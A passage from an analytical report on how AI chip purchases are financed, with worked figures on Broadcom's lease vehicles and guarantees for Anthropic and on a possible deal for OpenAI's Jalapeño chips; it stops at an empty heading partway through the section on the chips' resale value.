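These sums also rely on OpenAI's forecasts, and its forecast of cash burn for 2026 was much too low. Its 2027 forecast assumes that revenue will triple. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, OpenAI would take in $35 billion less and, unless it cut spending, would burn about $75 billion instead of $40 billion. That would use up most of its cash before the 2028 chips arrived.

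OpenAI is also less creditworthy than Anthropic, the customer in Broadcom's earlier deals. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and it took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. Lenders who were willing to rely on Anthropic's rent may reasonably ask OpenAI for more protection or a higher interest rate.

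OpenAI's many other commitments add to the problem, because it would have to pay those companies as well as the rent on Broadcom's chips. If demand for AI were lower than expected, OpenAI could also lose several options at once, because its revenue would fall short, investors would be less willing to buy its shares, and the chips would probably be worth less to anyone else.

On these figures, OpenAI can very probably afford the chips due in 2027. The first phase costs $18 billion, and OpenAI has several times that in cash even if it raises nothing more. Its ability to pay for the 2028 chips is much less certain, because it depends on either a successful stock market listing or rapid revenue growth, which had stopped by November. A $50 billion loan for several gigawatts would probably have to cover some of those later chips, so its lenders would be relying on growth that OpenAI hasn't yet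 achieved.

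## How a company created to own the chips borrows and leases them

Broadcom's June 2026 deal for Anthropic is the best guide to how a lease for OpenAI might work. OpenAI's terms are unpublished and could differ, so anything below about OpenAI is an inference from that deal.

In that deal, a special-purpose vehicle leases racks of chips to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), the custom AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom.

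Anthropic gets most of its computing equipment through broadly similar contracts. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

A separate company makes the risk easier for lenders to judge because it holds only the lease, the racks and the debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The arrangement also lets Broadcom, which backs most of the debt, specify exactly when it would have to pay and the most it could owe.

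Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the vehicle also keeps the borrowing off Anthropic's books. This matters less than it might seem, because US accounting rules normally require a company that leases equipment to record the rent it owes as a liability. If OpenAI used the same structure, its accounts would probably show a large lease obligation in place of a large loan. OpenAI would have to add the vehicle's debt to its accounts only if it both controlled the vehicle's most important decisions and had a significant share of its losses or profits.

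### At signing

Broadcom (2026) disclosed in its June quarterly report that on 8 June it arranged for Apollo to take over agreements to buy the racks, along with the related leases. These contracts were ready before the investors came in, so they had already settled what the vehicle would buy and who would pay it rent. Lenders would presumably want similar contracts from OpenAI, which had signed only a term sheet for deploying its racks when it announced the partnership.

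The investors committed $34.5 billion in loans, which the companies rounded to $35 billion. Atlas SP Partners, a structured-finance business within Apollo, added $800 million in equity, which in effect made it the vehicle's owner. These details come from Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

| Slice | Amount | Interest rate | Reported buyers | Broadcom's backing |
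|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point over US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Athene | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Atlas SP Partners | No |

(The junior slice is therefore $4.5 billion and not the $5 billion that subtraction from the rounded total gives.)

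The banks accepted just one percentage point more interest than they could earn on Treasuries, which are US government bonds. The senior notes had private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, which covers borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe. The ratings probably depend more on Broadcom than on Anthropic, because Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall on the senior notes if Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for too little to repay them.

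The junior lenders have no such promise, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Only part of that difference reflects Broadcom's backing. As Epoch AI notes, the A2 lenders also get repaid first, and they would have charged less for that reason alone.

The junior debt may cost slightly more than 8.5%. Bloomberg's sources said the notes sold at full face value, but The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors could buy them for 98 or 99 cents on the dollar, depending on how much they bought. If the vehicle repaid the notes in equal yearly instalments over five years, the discount would raise the investors' return to between 8.9% and 9.3%.

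Apollo both owns the vehicle, through Atlas, and lends to it, through Athene, its retirement business. The arrangers resold roughly half of the debt to other investors, which left about $17 billion with the firms that led the deal. Apollo called the deal the largest private financing ever, according to Quartz. That depends on what counts as private, because *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street's Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) lists two larger deals, $49 billion for the merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery and $38 billion for Oracle's data centres.

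Atlas, the owner, has only $800 million at stake, just over 2% of the $35.3 billion the vehicle raised. Together with the junior notes, that money would absorb losses of up to 15% before the senior lenders needed Broadcom's help. Computers can lose that much value quickly, so senior lenders would be unlikely to accept so little protection at these rates without Broadcom's backing. If Broadcom offered less support for OpenAI's chips, the lenders would probably want more equity or more junior debt beneath them.

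### At delivery

The lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, rather than all at once in June. Equal instalments would be about $2.2 billion each. Epoch AI expected the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The vehicle spends each instalment on racks, which then serve as security for the loan.

The company probably makes the purchase in instalments. Broadcom told shareholders that its exposure would rise as the racks went into service, which makes sense only if the debt rises too. Cape Fear Advisors instead describes the purchase as a single payment at the start.

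Paying in stages protects the lenders because the amount they have lent never far exceeds the value of the racks securing it. It also spares Anthropic from paying rent on a full gigawatt of equipment while most of it is still in the factory. But the staged payments led some investors to stay out of the deal, according to The Paypers. A lender that has promised $100 million has to keep all of it available but earns full interest only on the part the vehicle has drawn. If the vehicle has drawn half the money on average over the first year, a lender charging 5.75% earns about $2.9 million in interest, plus any fee on the undrawn money, instead of $5.75 million.

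This could be a bigger obstacle for OpenAI. Broadcom plans to spread OpenAI's deliveries over 2027 and 2028, so lenders who committed to both years at once might wait two years until all their money is invested. Broadcom could avoid this by raising the money in two or more parts.

It is less clear who receives the purchase money. Cape Fear Advisors says the vehicle pays Google for the hardware, while Broadcom's quarterly report mentions the purchase agreements without naming the seller. If Google is the seller, the $35 billion includes Google's profit, which doesn't appear in Broadcom's revenue. That would help explain why a gigawatt in this deal costs about three times what the analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated. OpenAI's own chip may cost less per gigawatt than Anthropic's, partly because its price would include no profit for Google.

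The loan pays for the racks but not the buildings. Anthropic's racks go into data centres run by Fluidstack, which other lenders have financed separately. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt for five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, or roughly $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Anthropic therefore pays for its chips and buildings under different contracts, and it can't earn anything from either until it has both. OpenAI too would have to pay for space and power on top of any rent for its chips.

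### In a normal year

Once all the racks are running, Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle each year. The vehicle first pays interest and part of the principal to the senior lenders, then pays the junior lenders. Anything left over belongs to Atlas.

The vehicle has to pay more in principal than in interest. A full year's interest is $1.38 billion on the A2 notes and a little over $380 million on the B notes. Repaying the $34.5 billion principal over five years averages $6.9 billion a year.

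The companies haven't published the rent schedule for the June lease. Rent may well be due every quarter, as it is under Anthropic's separate equipment lease with Broadcom, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Under that separate lease, Anthropic can put off paying because Broadcom accepts interest-bearing notes in place of cash for the rent. Broadcom can wait for the cash because it has other income. The June vehicle could hardly offer the same terms, because rent is its only income and it needs cash to pay its lenders.

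The arrangement depends on the lab's ability to keep paying, because a lease fixes how much the lab owes but doesn't guarantee that it will have the money. In an April filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom wrote that use of the computing capacity under its wider supply agreement with Google and Anthropic was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The risk would be greater with OpenAI, which loses far more money than Anthropic does.

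### At the end of the lease

If five years of rent cover the whole debt, the vehicle will own a gigawatt of old racks outright. Atlas could then have the vehicle lease them out again, sell them or scrap them. It has not been reported whether Anthropic has a right to buy the racks or extend the lease.

Atlas stands to gain the most from whatever value the racks have left. If, for illustration, they could still be sold for 5% of the $35.3 billion the vehicle raised, the sale would bring in nearly $1.8 billion, more than twice what Atlas put in. If they were worthless, Atlas would have only whatever profit the rent had included.

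The rent may not cover the whole debt, however. Communications Today describes the lenders' security as mainly the lease payments, "along with the unknown long-term value of the chips". That could refer only to what happens in a default, or it could mean that the vehicle will still owe money after five years and will have to sell the racks or lease them again to pay it off. In the second case, the junior lenders would be relying on the second-hand market even if Anthropic never missed a payment. Cape Fear Advisors reviewed the filings of the companies involved and found no estimate of what the racks would sell for by then.

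### The AI XPV Platform

The June deal was the first under the AI XPV Platform, Broadcom's programme for financing more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. Epoch AI uses the name for the company that owns Anthropic's racks, but Broadcom and its partners use it for the whole programme, under which each deal could have its own vehicle.

The platform is closer to a plan for repeating the June deal than to a fund that already holds money. The only sum in the June announcement was $35 billion for Anthropic, which covers a little more than 1 gigawatt, or about a twentieth of the 20-gigawatt target. At the same price, the full target would cost $700 billion. At the lower price of OpenAI's first phase, $14 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $280 billion. Since June, Broadcom has arranged a larger financing for Anthropic.

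Apollo and Blackstone could hardly supply $700 billion between them, because most of the money they manage is already invested elsewhere. Apollo and its partners called the two firms "initial anchor investors", which suggests that they always meant to bring in others. Epoch AI expects bringing in others to become easier with each deal, because lenders will be able to reuse the contracts, compare prices and see whether the labs pay on time. That is plausible, but Anthropic's racks only began to go into service in mid-2026, so by December the lenders had seen a few months of rent at most.

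Broadcom and its partners named OpenAI when they announced the platform, which shows that Broadcom intended to use the platform for OpenAI. It does not show that any investor had agreed to lend.

The financing discussed in October is likely part of the platform, though no report says so. Whether it is may make little practical difference, because each deal has its own terms, and knowing that OpenAI's deal was part of the platform would not reveal its terms.

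### What the rent on OpenAI's chips might be

The following hypothetical example applies the interest rates and lease length of the June deal to the two reported sums, $50 billion and $30 billion.

The standard formula for repaying a loan in equal instalments is

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of yearly payments. It works like a fixed-rate mortgage. The payment stays the same, but the borrower pays mostly interest on a large debt at first and less as the debt shrinks.

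The June debt has an average interest rate of about 6.1%, assuming the A1 notes pay 5.75%, like the A2 notes. The A1 rate depends on Treasury yields, but the A1 slice is so small that a 5% rate would lower the average only to 6.0%.

At 6.1% interest over five years, **repaying a $50 billion loan would take about $11.9 billion a year, and a $30 billion loan about $7.1 billion**. On the larger loan, the vehicle would pay its lenders $59.5 billion in total, including $9.5 billion in interest. Interest would fall from $3.1 billion of the first payment to $0.7 billion of the last. The same calculation for Anthropic's $34.5 billion gives about $8.2 billion a year.

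OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so $11.9 billion is 24% of it and $7.1 billion is 14%. Those percentages would fall if revenue grew before the chips arrived.

The actual rent could differ somewhat. Paying every quarter would lower the yearly cost of the $50 billion loan slightly, to $11.7 billion, because the vehicle would repay its lenders sooner. But the rent would probably also have to cover the vehicle's running costs and a profit for its owner. The example also assumes that the vehicle borrows everything on one day. With deliveries spread over 2027 and 2028, OpenAI's payments would start small and reach the full amount only when the last racks were in place.

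OpenAI might also have to pay a higher interest rate than Anthropic, since it is a riskier borrower. If the whole $50 billion cost 8.5%, the rate on Anthropic's junior debt, the yearly payment would be about $12.7 billion, an increase of $0.8 billion, or 7%. The payment rises proportionally less than the rate because most of each payment repays the principal, and that part depends on the length of the lease.

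### Why the lease lasts five years

This table keeps the rate at 6.1% and changes only the length of the lease.

| Length of lease | Yearly payment on $30 billion | Yearly payment on $50 billion | Total interest on $50 billion | Still owed on $50 billion after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.2 billion | $18.7 billion | $6.2 billion | Nothing |
| 5 years | $7.1 billion | $11.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $21.8 billion |
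| 7 years | $5.4 billion | $9.0 billion | $12.9 billion | $31.1 billion |

A company short of cash would prefer a seven-year lease. On the $50 billion loan, OpenAI's payments would be $2.9 billion a year lower than under a five-year lease, but it would pay $3.4 billion more in interest overall. In the sixth and seventh years, it would still be paying for chips that might cost more to run than they were worth, and it would probably be renting newer ones too.

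Lenders care more about the last column. If OpenAI stopped paying after three years, the lenders would have to recover the balance from three-year-old chips. Suppose the chips cost $50 billion and lose $10 billion of value each year, so they are worth $20 billion by then. The lenders would be $1.8 billion short with a five-year lease and $11.1 billion short with a seven-year lease. If the chips instead lost a third of their remaining value each year, they would be worth $14.8 billion after three years, and the shortfalls would grow to $7.0 billion and $16.3 billion.

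Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth. When the June deal closed, investors were already debating how quickly AI processors lose value, The Paypers reported. That uncertainty gives lenders a reason to want their money back early, because a lender who is owed less after three years has less to lose if the chips lose value faster than expected.

Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment run for five years, while some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub. The first lease on the buildings at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites built for Anthropic, lasts ten years. A building or a power connection can serve several generations of chips, so its lenders can wait longer to be repaid.

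Even five years leaves a gap in these examples, partly because equal payments repay less of the loan in the early years, when more of each payment goes to interest. A smaller loan would help, but someone else would have to put up the rest of the purchase price. The vehicle could also charge more rent at the start and less later, so that the debt fell faster than the value of the chips. OpenAI would then make its largest payments in 2027 and 2028, when it expects to burn tens of billions of dollars a year.

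## What Broadcom promises lenders, and how much it could lose

If a lab stops paying rent partway through a five-year lease, the chips may sell for less than the special-purpose vehicle still owes. In both of its financings for Anthropic, Broadcom promised to make up the difference for the senior lenders. It calls the October promise residual value support, and the June one works much the same way. Broadcom pays nothing upfront and may never have to pay, but it could lose up to about $72.5 billion on the two deals, more than its own debt.

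No report confirms that Broadcom would make the same promise for OpenAI's chips, so the OpenAI figures below are inferences.

### How the promise works

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators, contains the fullest official description of the June promise. Broadcom backs Anthropic's lease obligations for five years, so it would have to pay if Anthropic failed to meet them. It wouldn't have to pay just because chip prices fell, since the lenders would still be repaid from the rent.

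After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The filing lists these as alternatives and doesn't rank them, so Broadcom can presumably choose whichever costs it less. If it took over the lease, it would owe the rent and could look for another tenant to cover some of it. If it sold the racks, Epoch AI explains, the money would go to the lenders, and Broadcom would then pay whatever the senior lenders were still short:

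Broadcom's payment = max(0, senior debt outstanding − proceeds from the chips)

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers, so Broadcom pays nothing if the chips raise enough to repay the senior debt. The payment on the June deal also can't exceed $29 billion, which is less than the $30 billion of debt that Broadcom backs. The cap is probably lower because the vehicle borrows in stages, and Anthropic's rent will have paid off some of the early debt before it draws the last instalment.

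Broadcom would probably have a claim against the lab for anything it paid, as guarantors usually do. But it would be one of many creditors of a company that had run out of money.

Less is known about the October promise. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the support equals the senior portion of the financing. 황 (2026) points out in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* that the companies haven't disclosed the conditions for payment.

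The conditions matter because "residual value" normally means what equipment is worth at the end of a lease. A promise to cover that value could cost Broadcom money even if Anthropic never missed a payment, because after five years the vehicle might still owe more senior debt than the old chips would fetch. Nothing published shows that the October promise covers that shortfall, but any support for OpenAI's chips would raise the same question.

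### A default, worked through

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab stops paying when its vehicle still owes $24 billion of senior debt, roughly what would remain of the June deal's $30 billion after a year of equal payments. The chips sell for $10 billion, all of which goes to the senior lenders. **Broadcom pays them the remaining $14 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing**.

The table shows how the outcome changes with the sale price, assuming the vehicle also owes $3.7 billion of junior debt. That is about how much of the June junior notes would remain after a year.

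| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive in total | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $24 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |
| $26 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $2 billion |

Until the price reaches $24 billion, every extra dollar from the sale saves Broadcom a dollar without changing what either group of lenders gets. Broadcom therefore has the strongest reason to get a good price, and it probably knows more than the lenders about who could use the chips.

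A later default would usually cost Broadcom less. Two years later, the senior debt would be down to about $13 billion. Broadcom would pay $3 billion if the chips still sold for $10 billion, or $8 billion if they sold for half that.

Broadcom could spread the cost by taking over the lease. Repaying $24 billion over four years at 5.75% takes about $6.9 billion a year. If Broadcom found a tenant paying $3 billion a year, it would have to add $3.9 billion a year, or $15.5 billion in total. That is more than the $14 billion in the example, but Broadcom wouldn't have to pay it all at once or sell the chips into a weak market.

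The choice could matter a great deal to the junior lenders. If Broadcom had to pay the full rent when it took over the lease, some of that rent would go to them, even though Broadcom never promised them anything. Broadcom might therefore prefer a sale. The published terms don't specify how much of the rent it would owe.

### What the promise is worth

The gap between the June interest rates, 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the junior debt, is a rough measure of what the promise is worth. On $30 billion, that gap comes to $825 million in the first full year. The annual amount shrinks as the vehicle repays the debt, and the total over five years of equal payments is about $2.6 billion.

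Counting the small discount on the junior notes as part of those lenders' return raises the estimate to between $2.9 billion and $3.3 billion.

Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of the promise, because part of the gap reflects the fact that senior lenders are repaid before junior lenders. Without the promise, if the chips in the example sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would lose a sixth of their money and the junior lenders would lose all of theirs.

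The size of that part is unknown, because nobody sold senior notes without the promise. If the rate without it had been 7%, for instance, the promise would have saved 1.25 percentage points of interest, or about $1.2 billion over the five years.

Broadcom's promise may have been worth more than the upper bound. The vehicle had to sell only $4.5 billion of debt at 8.5%. Without the promise, it might have had to pay a higher rate to borrow all $34.5 billion, or it might not have found enough lenders, leaving a much smaller deal or none.

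These estimates imply rough odds of a default. A payment of $2.6 billion would be a fair price for covering a $14 billion loss if the chance of that loss were about 18%, and $1.2 billion would be fair if the chance were about 8%. Lenders probably thought a default was less likely than these odds, because they also charge for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to resell.

Broadcom's description of the June deal doesn't mention a fee for the promise. Broadcom's main reward is the sale of the chips. Stacy Rasgon estimates revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. At the 61% operating margin that Statementdog gives for Broadcom's chip division, that would be an operating profit of about $7 billion per gigawatt. The true figure may be lower, because custom AI chips are less profitable than some of the division's other products.

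On those numbers, the $14 billion loss in the example would wipe out the profit on two gigawatts, and the maximum loss of $29 billion the profit on about four. Broadcom has made two large promises, both for the same customer, and a default on one would probably mean a default on the other. If it had instead made many similar deals with unrelated risks, it could absorb the losses from a good number of them.

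### Adding up the exposure

Broadcom's maximum exposure was $29 billion in June. The October deal added about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the $63 billion total, according to two people cited in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The table applies the same 69% to the two sums reported for OpenAI.

| Financing | Total debt | Broadcom's maximum exposure | Running total |
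|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | $34.5 billion | $29 billion | $29 billion |
| Anthropic, October | $63 billion | $43.5 billion | $72.5 billion |
| OpenAI, if $30 billion | $30 billion | $20.7 billion (inferred) | $93.2 billion |
| OpenAI, if $50 billion | $50 billion | $34.5 billion (inferred) | $107 billion |

(The two OpenAI rows are alternatives, so each running total adds only one of them to the Anthropic deals.)

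Broadcom's October promise is larger than its June one but less risky per dollar backed. In October, the junior lenders put up $19.5 billion, enough to absorb a 31% loss before Broadcom had to pay, compared with about 15% in June. If each lab defaulted just after delivery and the chips sold for three-quarters of the money raised, Broadcom would owe about $3.5 billion on the June deal and nothing on the October one.

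OpenAI's lenders might not accept the October split. Because OpenAI is a riskier borrower than Anthropic, they could ask Broadcom to back 87% of the debt, as it did in June. Broadcom would then be backing $43.5 billion of a $50 billion loan, or $26.1 billion of a $30 billion loan. It might resist, since in the spring it was unwilling to finance OpenAI's first chips unless Microsoft shared the risk.

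Broadcom's combined exposure will probably peak below the sum of the maximums, because Anthropic will be paying off the June debt while Broadcom is still delivering later chips. Suppose the exposure peaks in mid-2027 on the June deal, in mid-2028 on the October deal and at the end of 2028 on a $50 billion deal for OpenAI. If each exposure then fell as it would under equal yearly payments, the combined peak would be about $95 billion rather than $107 billion.

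These totals leave out money that Broadcom may lend directly. Anthropic has disclosed plans to borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Broadcom would be an ordinary lender on that loan. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and the loan didn't overlap with the other deals, Broadcom could have as much as $114.5 billion at risk on Anthropic alone.

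Future deals could add far more. The Information estimated that Broadcom's financing plans could lead to guarantees on $700 billion of chip purchases, as quoted in Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. The same report called the backstop "very limited". It is limited because the lenders must first collect what the chips are worth, but $29 billion is still most of the June debt. If Broadcom backed 69% of the $700 billion, it would promise $483 billion, though not all of that would be outstanding at once.

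In September, an analyst at the research firm Melius asked whether Broadcom would typically promise $29 billion per gigawatt. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, declined to give an overall maximum and said the company would judge each deal separately. The October deal came less than eight weeks later.

### Could Broadcom pay?

Broadcom could pay for a default like the one in the example fairly easily. It reported free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, of $13.7 billion in the three months to 2 August 2026, which would almost cover the $14 billion. It also held $24 billion in cash.

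The maximum losses are much larger than that.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash, 2 August 2026 | $24 billion |
| Free cash flow at the latest quarterly rate | $55 billion a year |
| Broadcom's own debt, 2 August 2026 | $59 billion |
| Maximum exposure on the two Anthropic deals | $72.5 billion |
| The same, plus 69% of a $50 billion OpenAI deal | $107 billion |

Broadcom would need about 16 months of free cash flow to pay the maximum on the Anthropic deals, and almost two years if it also backed $34.5 billion for OpenAI. It would have to cut or stop its dividend, which costs about $12 billion a year, or borrow. It could also stop buying back shares, on which it spent $8.5 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year.

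Broadcom would owe the maximum only if the labs defaulted when their debts were highest and the chips were worthless. In the worked example, which is less extreme, Broadcom lost 58% of the debt it backed. At that rate, it would pay about $42 billion if Anthropic defaulted on both deals at their peaks, and about $62 billion if OpenAI also defaulted on a $50 billion loan.

The comparison with current cash flow understates Broadcom's risk, however, because much of that cash comes from selling AI chips. AI semiconductors brought in 56% of its revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic or OpenAI defaulted, Broadcom would lose one of its largest customers just as it had to pay that customer's lenders. The default might also be part of a wider fall in demand for AI, which would reduce Broadcom's sales to other customers and the resale value of the chips.

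Broadcom's software business would probably hold up better. It earns an operating profit of about $29 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. Broadcom could therefore survive losing its AI sales, but covering $72.5 billion would take about two and a half years of software operating profit.

At the start of May, Broadcom had also promised its suppliers that it would buy $128 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, by the end of fiscal 2028. It can't cancel these purchases without penalty. If a lab failed before receiving all its chips, Broadcom could owe money to lenders while also paying for components it couldn't use. Customers had signed contracts for $164.6 billion of future revenue, but a contract with a failed lab might be worth little.

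Broadcom warned shareholders in its June filing that backstops could reduce its financial flexibility. If it ran short of cash, it might need to borrow or sell shares, and it can't be sure of getting acceptable terms.

### How the promise appears in the accounts

Broadcom's balance sheet doesn't show a $29 billion debt for the June deal. The company made the promise on 8 June, five weeks after the end of the quarter the filing covers, so it described the deal in a note on later events. The note gives the maximum exposure and the possible remedies but no estimate of the likely loss. Broadcom names Apollo as the "investor partner" only in another part of the filing.

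Campbell and Pau noted that the joint press release in June didn't spell out Broadcom's role. Anyone who read only the release could have thought the outside investors were taking all the risk.

Thuener later described such guarantees as "contingent liabilities we view as low risk". A contingent liability is owed only if some event happens. US accounting rules generally require a company to record the fair value of a guarantee when it makes one, and to disclose the most it might have to pay. The fair value is roughly what someone would charge to take on the promise. If the interest-rate gap is a good guide, the fair value of the June guarantee is at most about $3 billion.

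Even that much is hard to find in Broadcom's accounts. Between early May and early August, the two balance sheet lines for miscellaneous liabilities rose by a combined $0.4 billion. Other changes may have hidden a larger entry, and few of the racks were in service by then. But Broadcom is clearly recording the promise as a small expected cost, not as a $29 billion debt.

Thuener also called the guarantees "modest". They cover most of a $34.5 billion loan, so she may have meant that she expects Broadcom to lose little on them. She based her view on the labs' growing profitability and on the chips holding their value. Both assumptions would probably fail in a slump, which is when the lenders would need the guarantees.

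On 27 October, the day after it announced the second deal, Broadcom told regulators about an obligation. According to AiSeek, it filed the report under the category for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. The annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 1 November should describe both promises more fully, and will be the first audited account of them.

A default could put the vehicle's remaining debt on Broadcom's balance sheet. Broadcom, like OpenAI, would have to include that debt if it controlled the vehicle and had a significant share of its losses or profits. The guarantee may already expose Broadcom to enough of the losses. If Broadcom took over the lease or directed the sale of the racks after a default, it might also gain control.

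### The rating agencies' views

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and they can count a promise as debt even if it isn't recorded as debt in the company's accounts. In June, S&P wrote that the first Anthropic deal would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit because the backstop was a "debt-like obligation", according to Newsquawk.

S&P treated a similar promise by Meta more leniently. When Meta guaranteed part of the value of a data centre owned by a separate company, S&P added nothing to Meta's debt, according to IFR, a financial news service. S&P didn't expect Meta to pay because an independent appraisal had valued the data centre at far more than the guaranteed amount, but it reserved the right to change its mind. Broadcom's promise is riskier because chips lose value faster than buildings and the debt it backed in June was about 85% of the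 money raised.

Before these financings, S&P had raised Broadcom's own rating to A-, comfortably within investment grade. It thought the company's software and non-AI chips would cushion it enough if AI spending slowed, according to *S&P Global Ratings upgrades Broadcom to 'A-' on AI momentum*. S&P then expected revenue of nearly $84 billion in fiscal 2026, but Broadcom is now on course for about $106 billion. It has more money to meet its promises than S&P expected, but it also depends more on AI.

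Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, KSL reported, but warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom made several such deals in a short period to meet the labs' funding needs. Broadcom made its two promises to Anthropic's lenders within five months. If it also backed a loan for OpenAI by the end of the year, that would be its third in under seven months.

Bank of America's credit analysts tried to measure the danger in August. (The bank isn't a rating agency, and it later helped to arrange the October deal.) They used leverage, which compares a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Leverage of 2 means that the debt equals two years of those earnings. Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom Credit* gives the results:

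| Scenario | Broadcom's leverage |
|---|---|
| Base case | Falls from 0.8 in 2026 to 0.4 in 2028 |
| Widespread defaults, chips sell for too little, no earnings from AI | About 2.2 in 2027–28 |
| The chips also prove unsellable and Broadcom takes on all the vehicles' debt | About 3 by the end of 2028, after subtracting cash |

The analysts concluded that the financing programme alone wouldn't significantly weaken Broadcom's credit, but they lowered their recommendation on its debt to neutral. Their estimates look plausible given Broadcom's latest results. Its own debt is about 0.7 times its annual earnings at the latest quarter's rate. Counting the full $72.5 billion of promises as debt would raise that ratio to 1.6, and adding $34.5 billion for OpenAI would raise it to about 2.1. These ratios assume that AI earnings continue, and they would be much higher if those earnings slumped.

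Some investors have already become more cautious. iTiger's *AI Chip Financing Guarantees Push Broadcom's Credit Risk Metrics Higher* linked an August rise in measures of Broadcom's credit risk to the company's guarantees.

The chance that Broadcom will have to pay depends first on the labs' credit. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+, the highest grade below investment grade, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). KBRA relied on selected company data. Anthropic's rating is four steps below S&P's A- for Broadcom, which helps explain why senior lenders wanted Broadcom's promise. OpenAI's lenders would have even more reason to ask for such a promise.

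## What the chips would be worth without OpenAI

If OpenAI stopped paying rent, its lenders would need to find someone else who wanted the chips. The junior lenders would depend on this most, but Broadcom would too if it had promised to cover the senior lenders' shortfall.

Whether another company could use the chips would matter even if OpenAI never defaulted, because a company in financial difficulty often asks for a lower rent. If nobody else could use the chips, the lenders would gain little by taking them back and might have to agree. A lender with Nvidia chips could refuse and rent them to another company.

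### Jalapeño's design and progress

The Jalapeño chip can run AI models but isn't meant to train them. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled it on 24 June 2026 and said they had taken it from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Mass production comes later. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025 at about 16 months.

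In June, OpenAI said only that the chip's performance per watt would be substantially better than the state of the art. It gave figures on 25 August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The tests used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Nvidia system compared | Jalapeño's peak work per watt | Response time, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
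|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

OpenAI supplied these numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. They note that the tests used single questions and answers, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of AI agents. They also consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because the GB200 and GB300 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the company was already starting to ship the next one, Rubin.

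Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin did in its early results, but about the same amount per dollar. A buyer of used chips would care about both figures, and the second suggests that Jalapeño is competitive with Rubin rather than far ahead. Jalapeño could still improve, because the Rubin results relied on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words at once for the large model to check, and OpenAI had not yet used this on Jalapeño.

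Few of the chips will be in use before 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that by September 2025, an internal plan to introduce the chip in the second quarter of 2026 had slipped to the third. OpenAI now plans to begin deploying it by the end of 2026 and expects to have only a limited number of systems in place by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the first production run to arrive late in 2027. They also say OpenAI would be gathering reliability data with its data-centre partners through January. Anyone who agrees to lend before then will have no record of how often the chips fail in daily use.

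### Who else could use it

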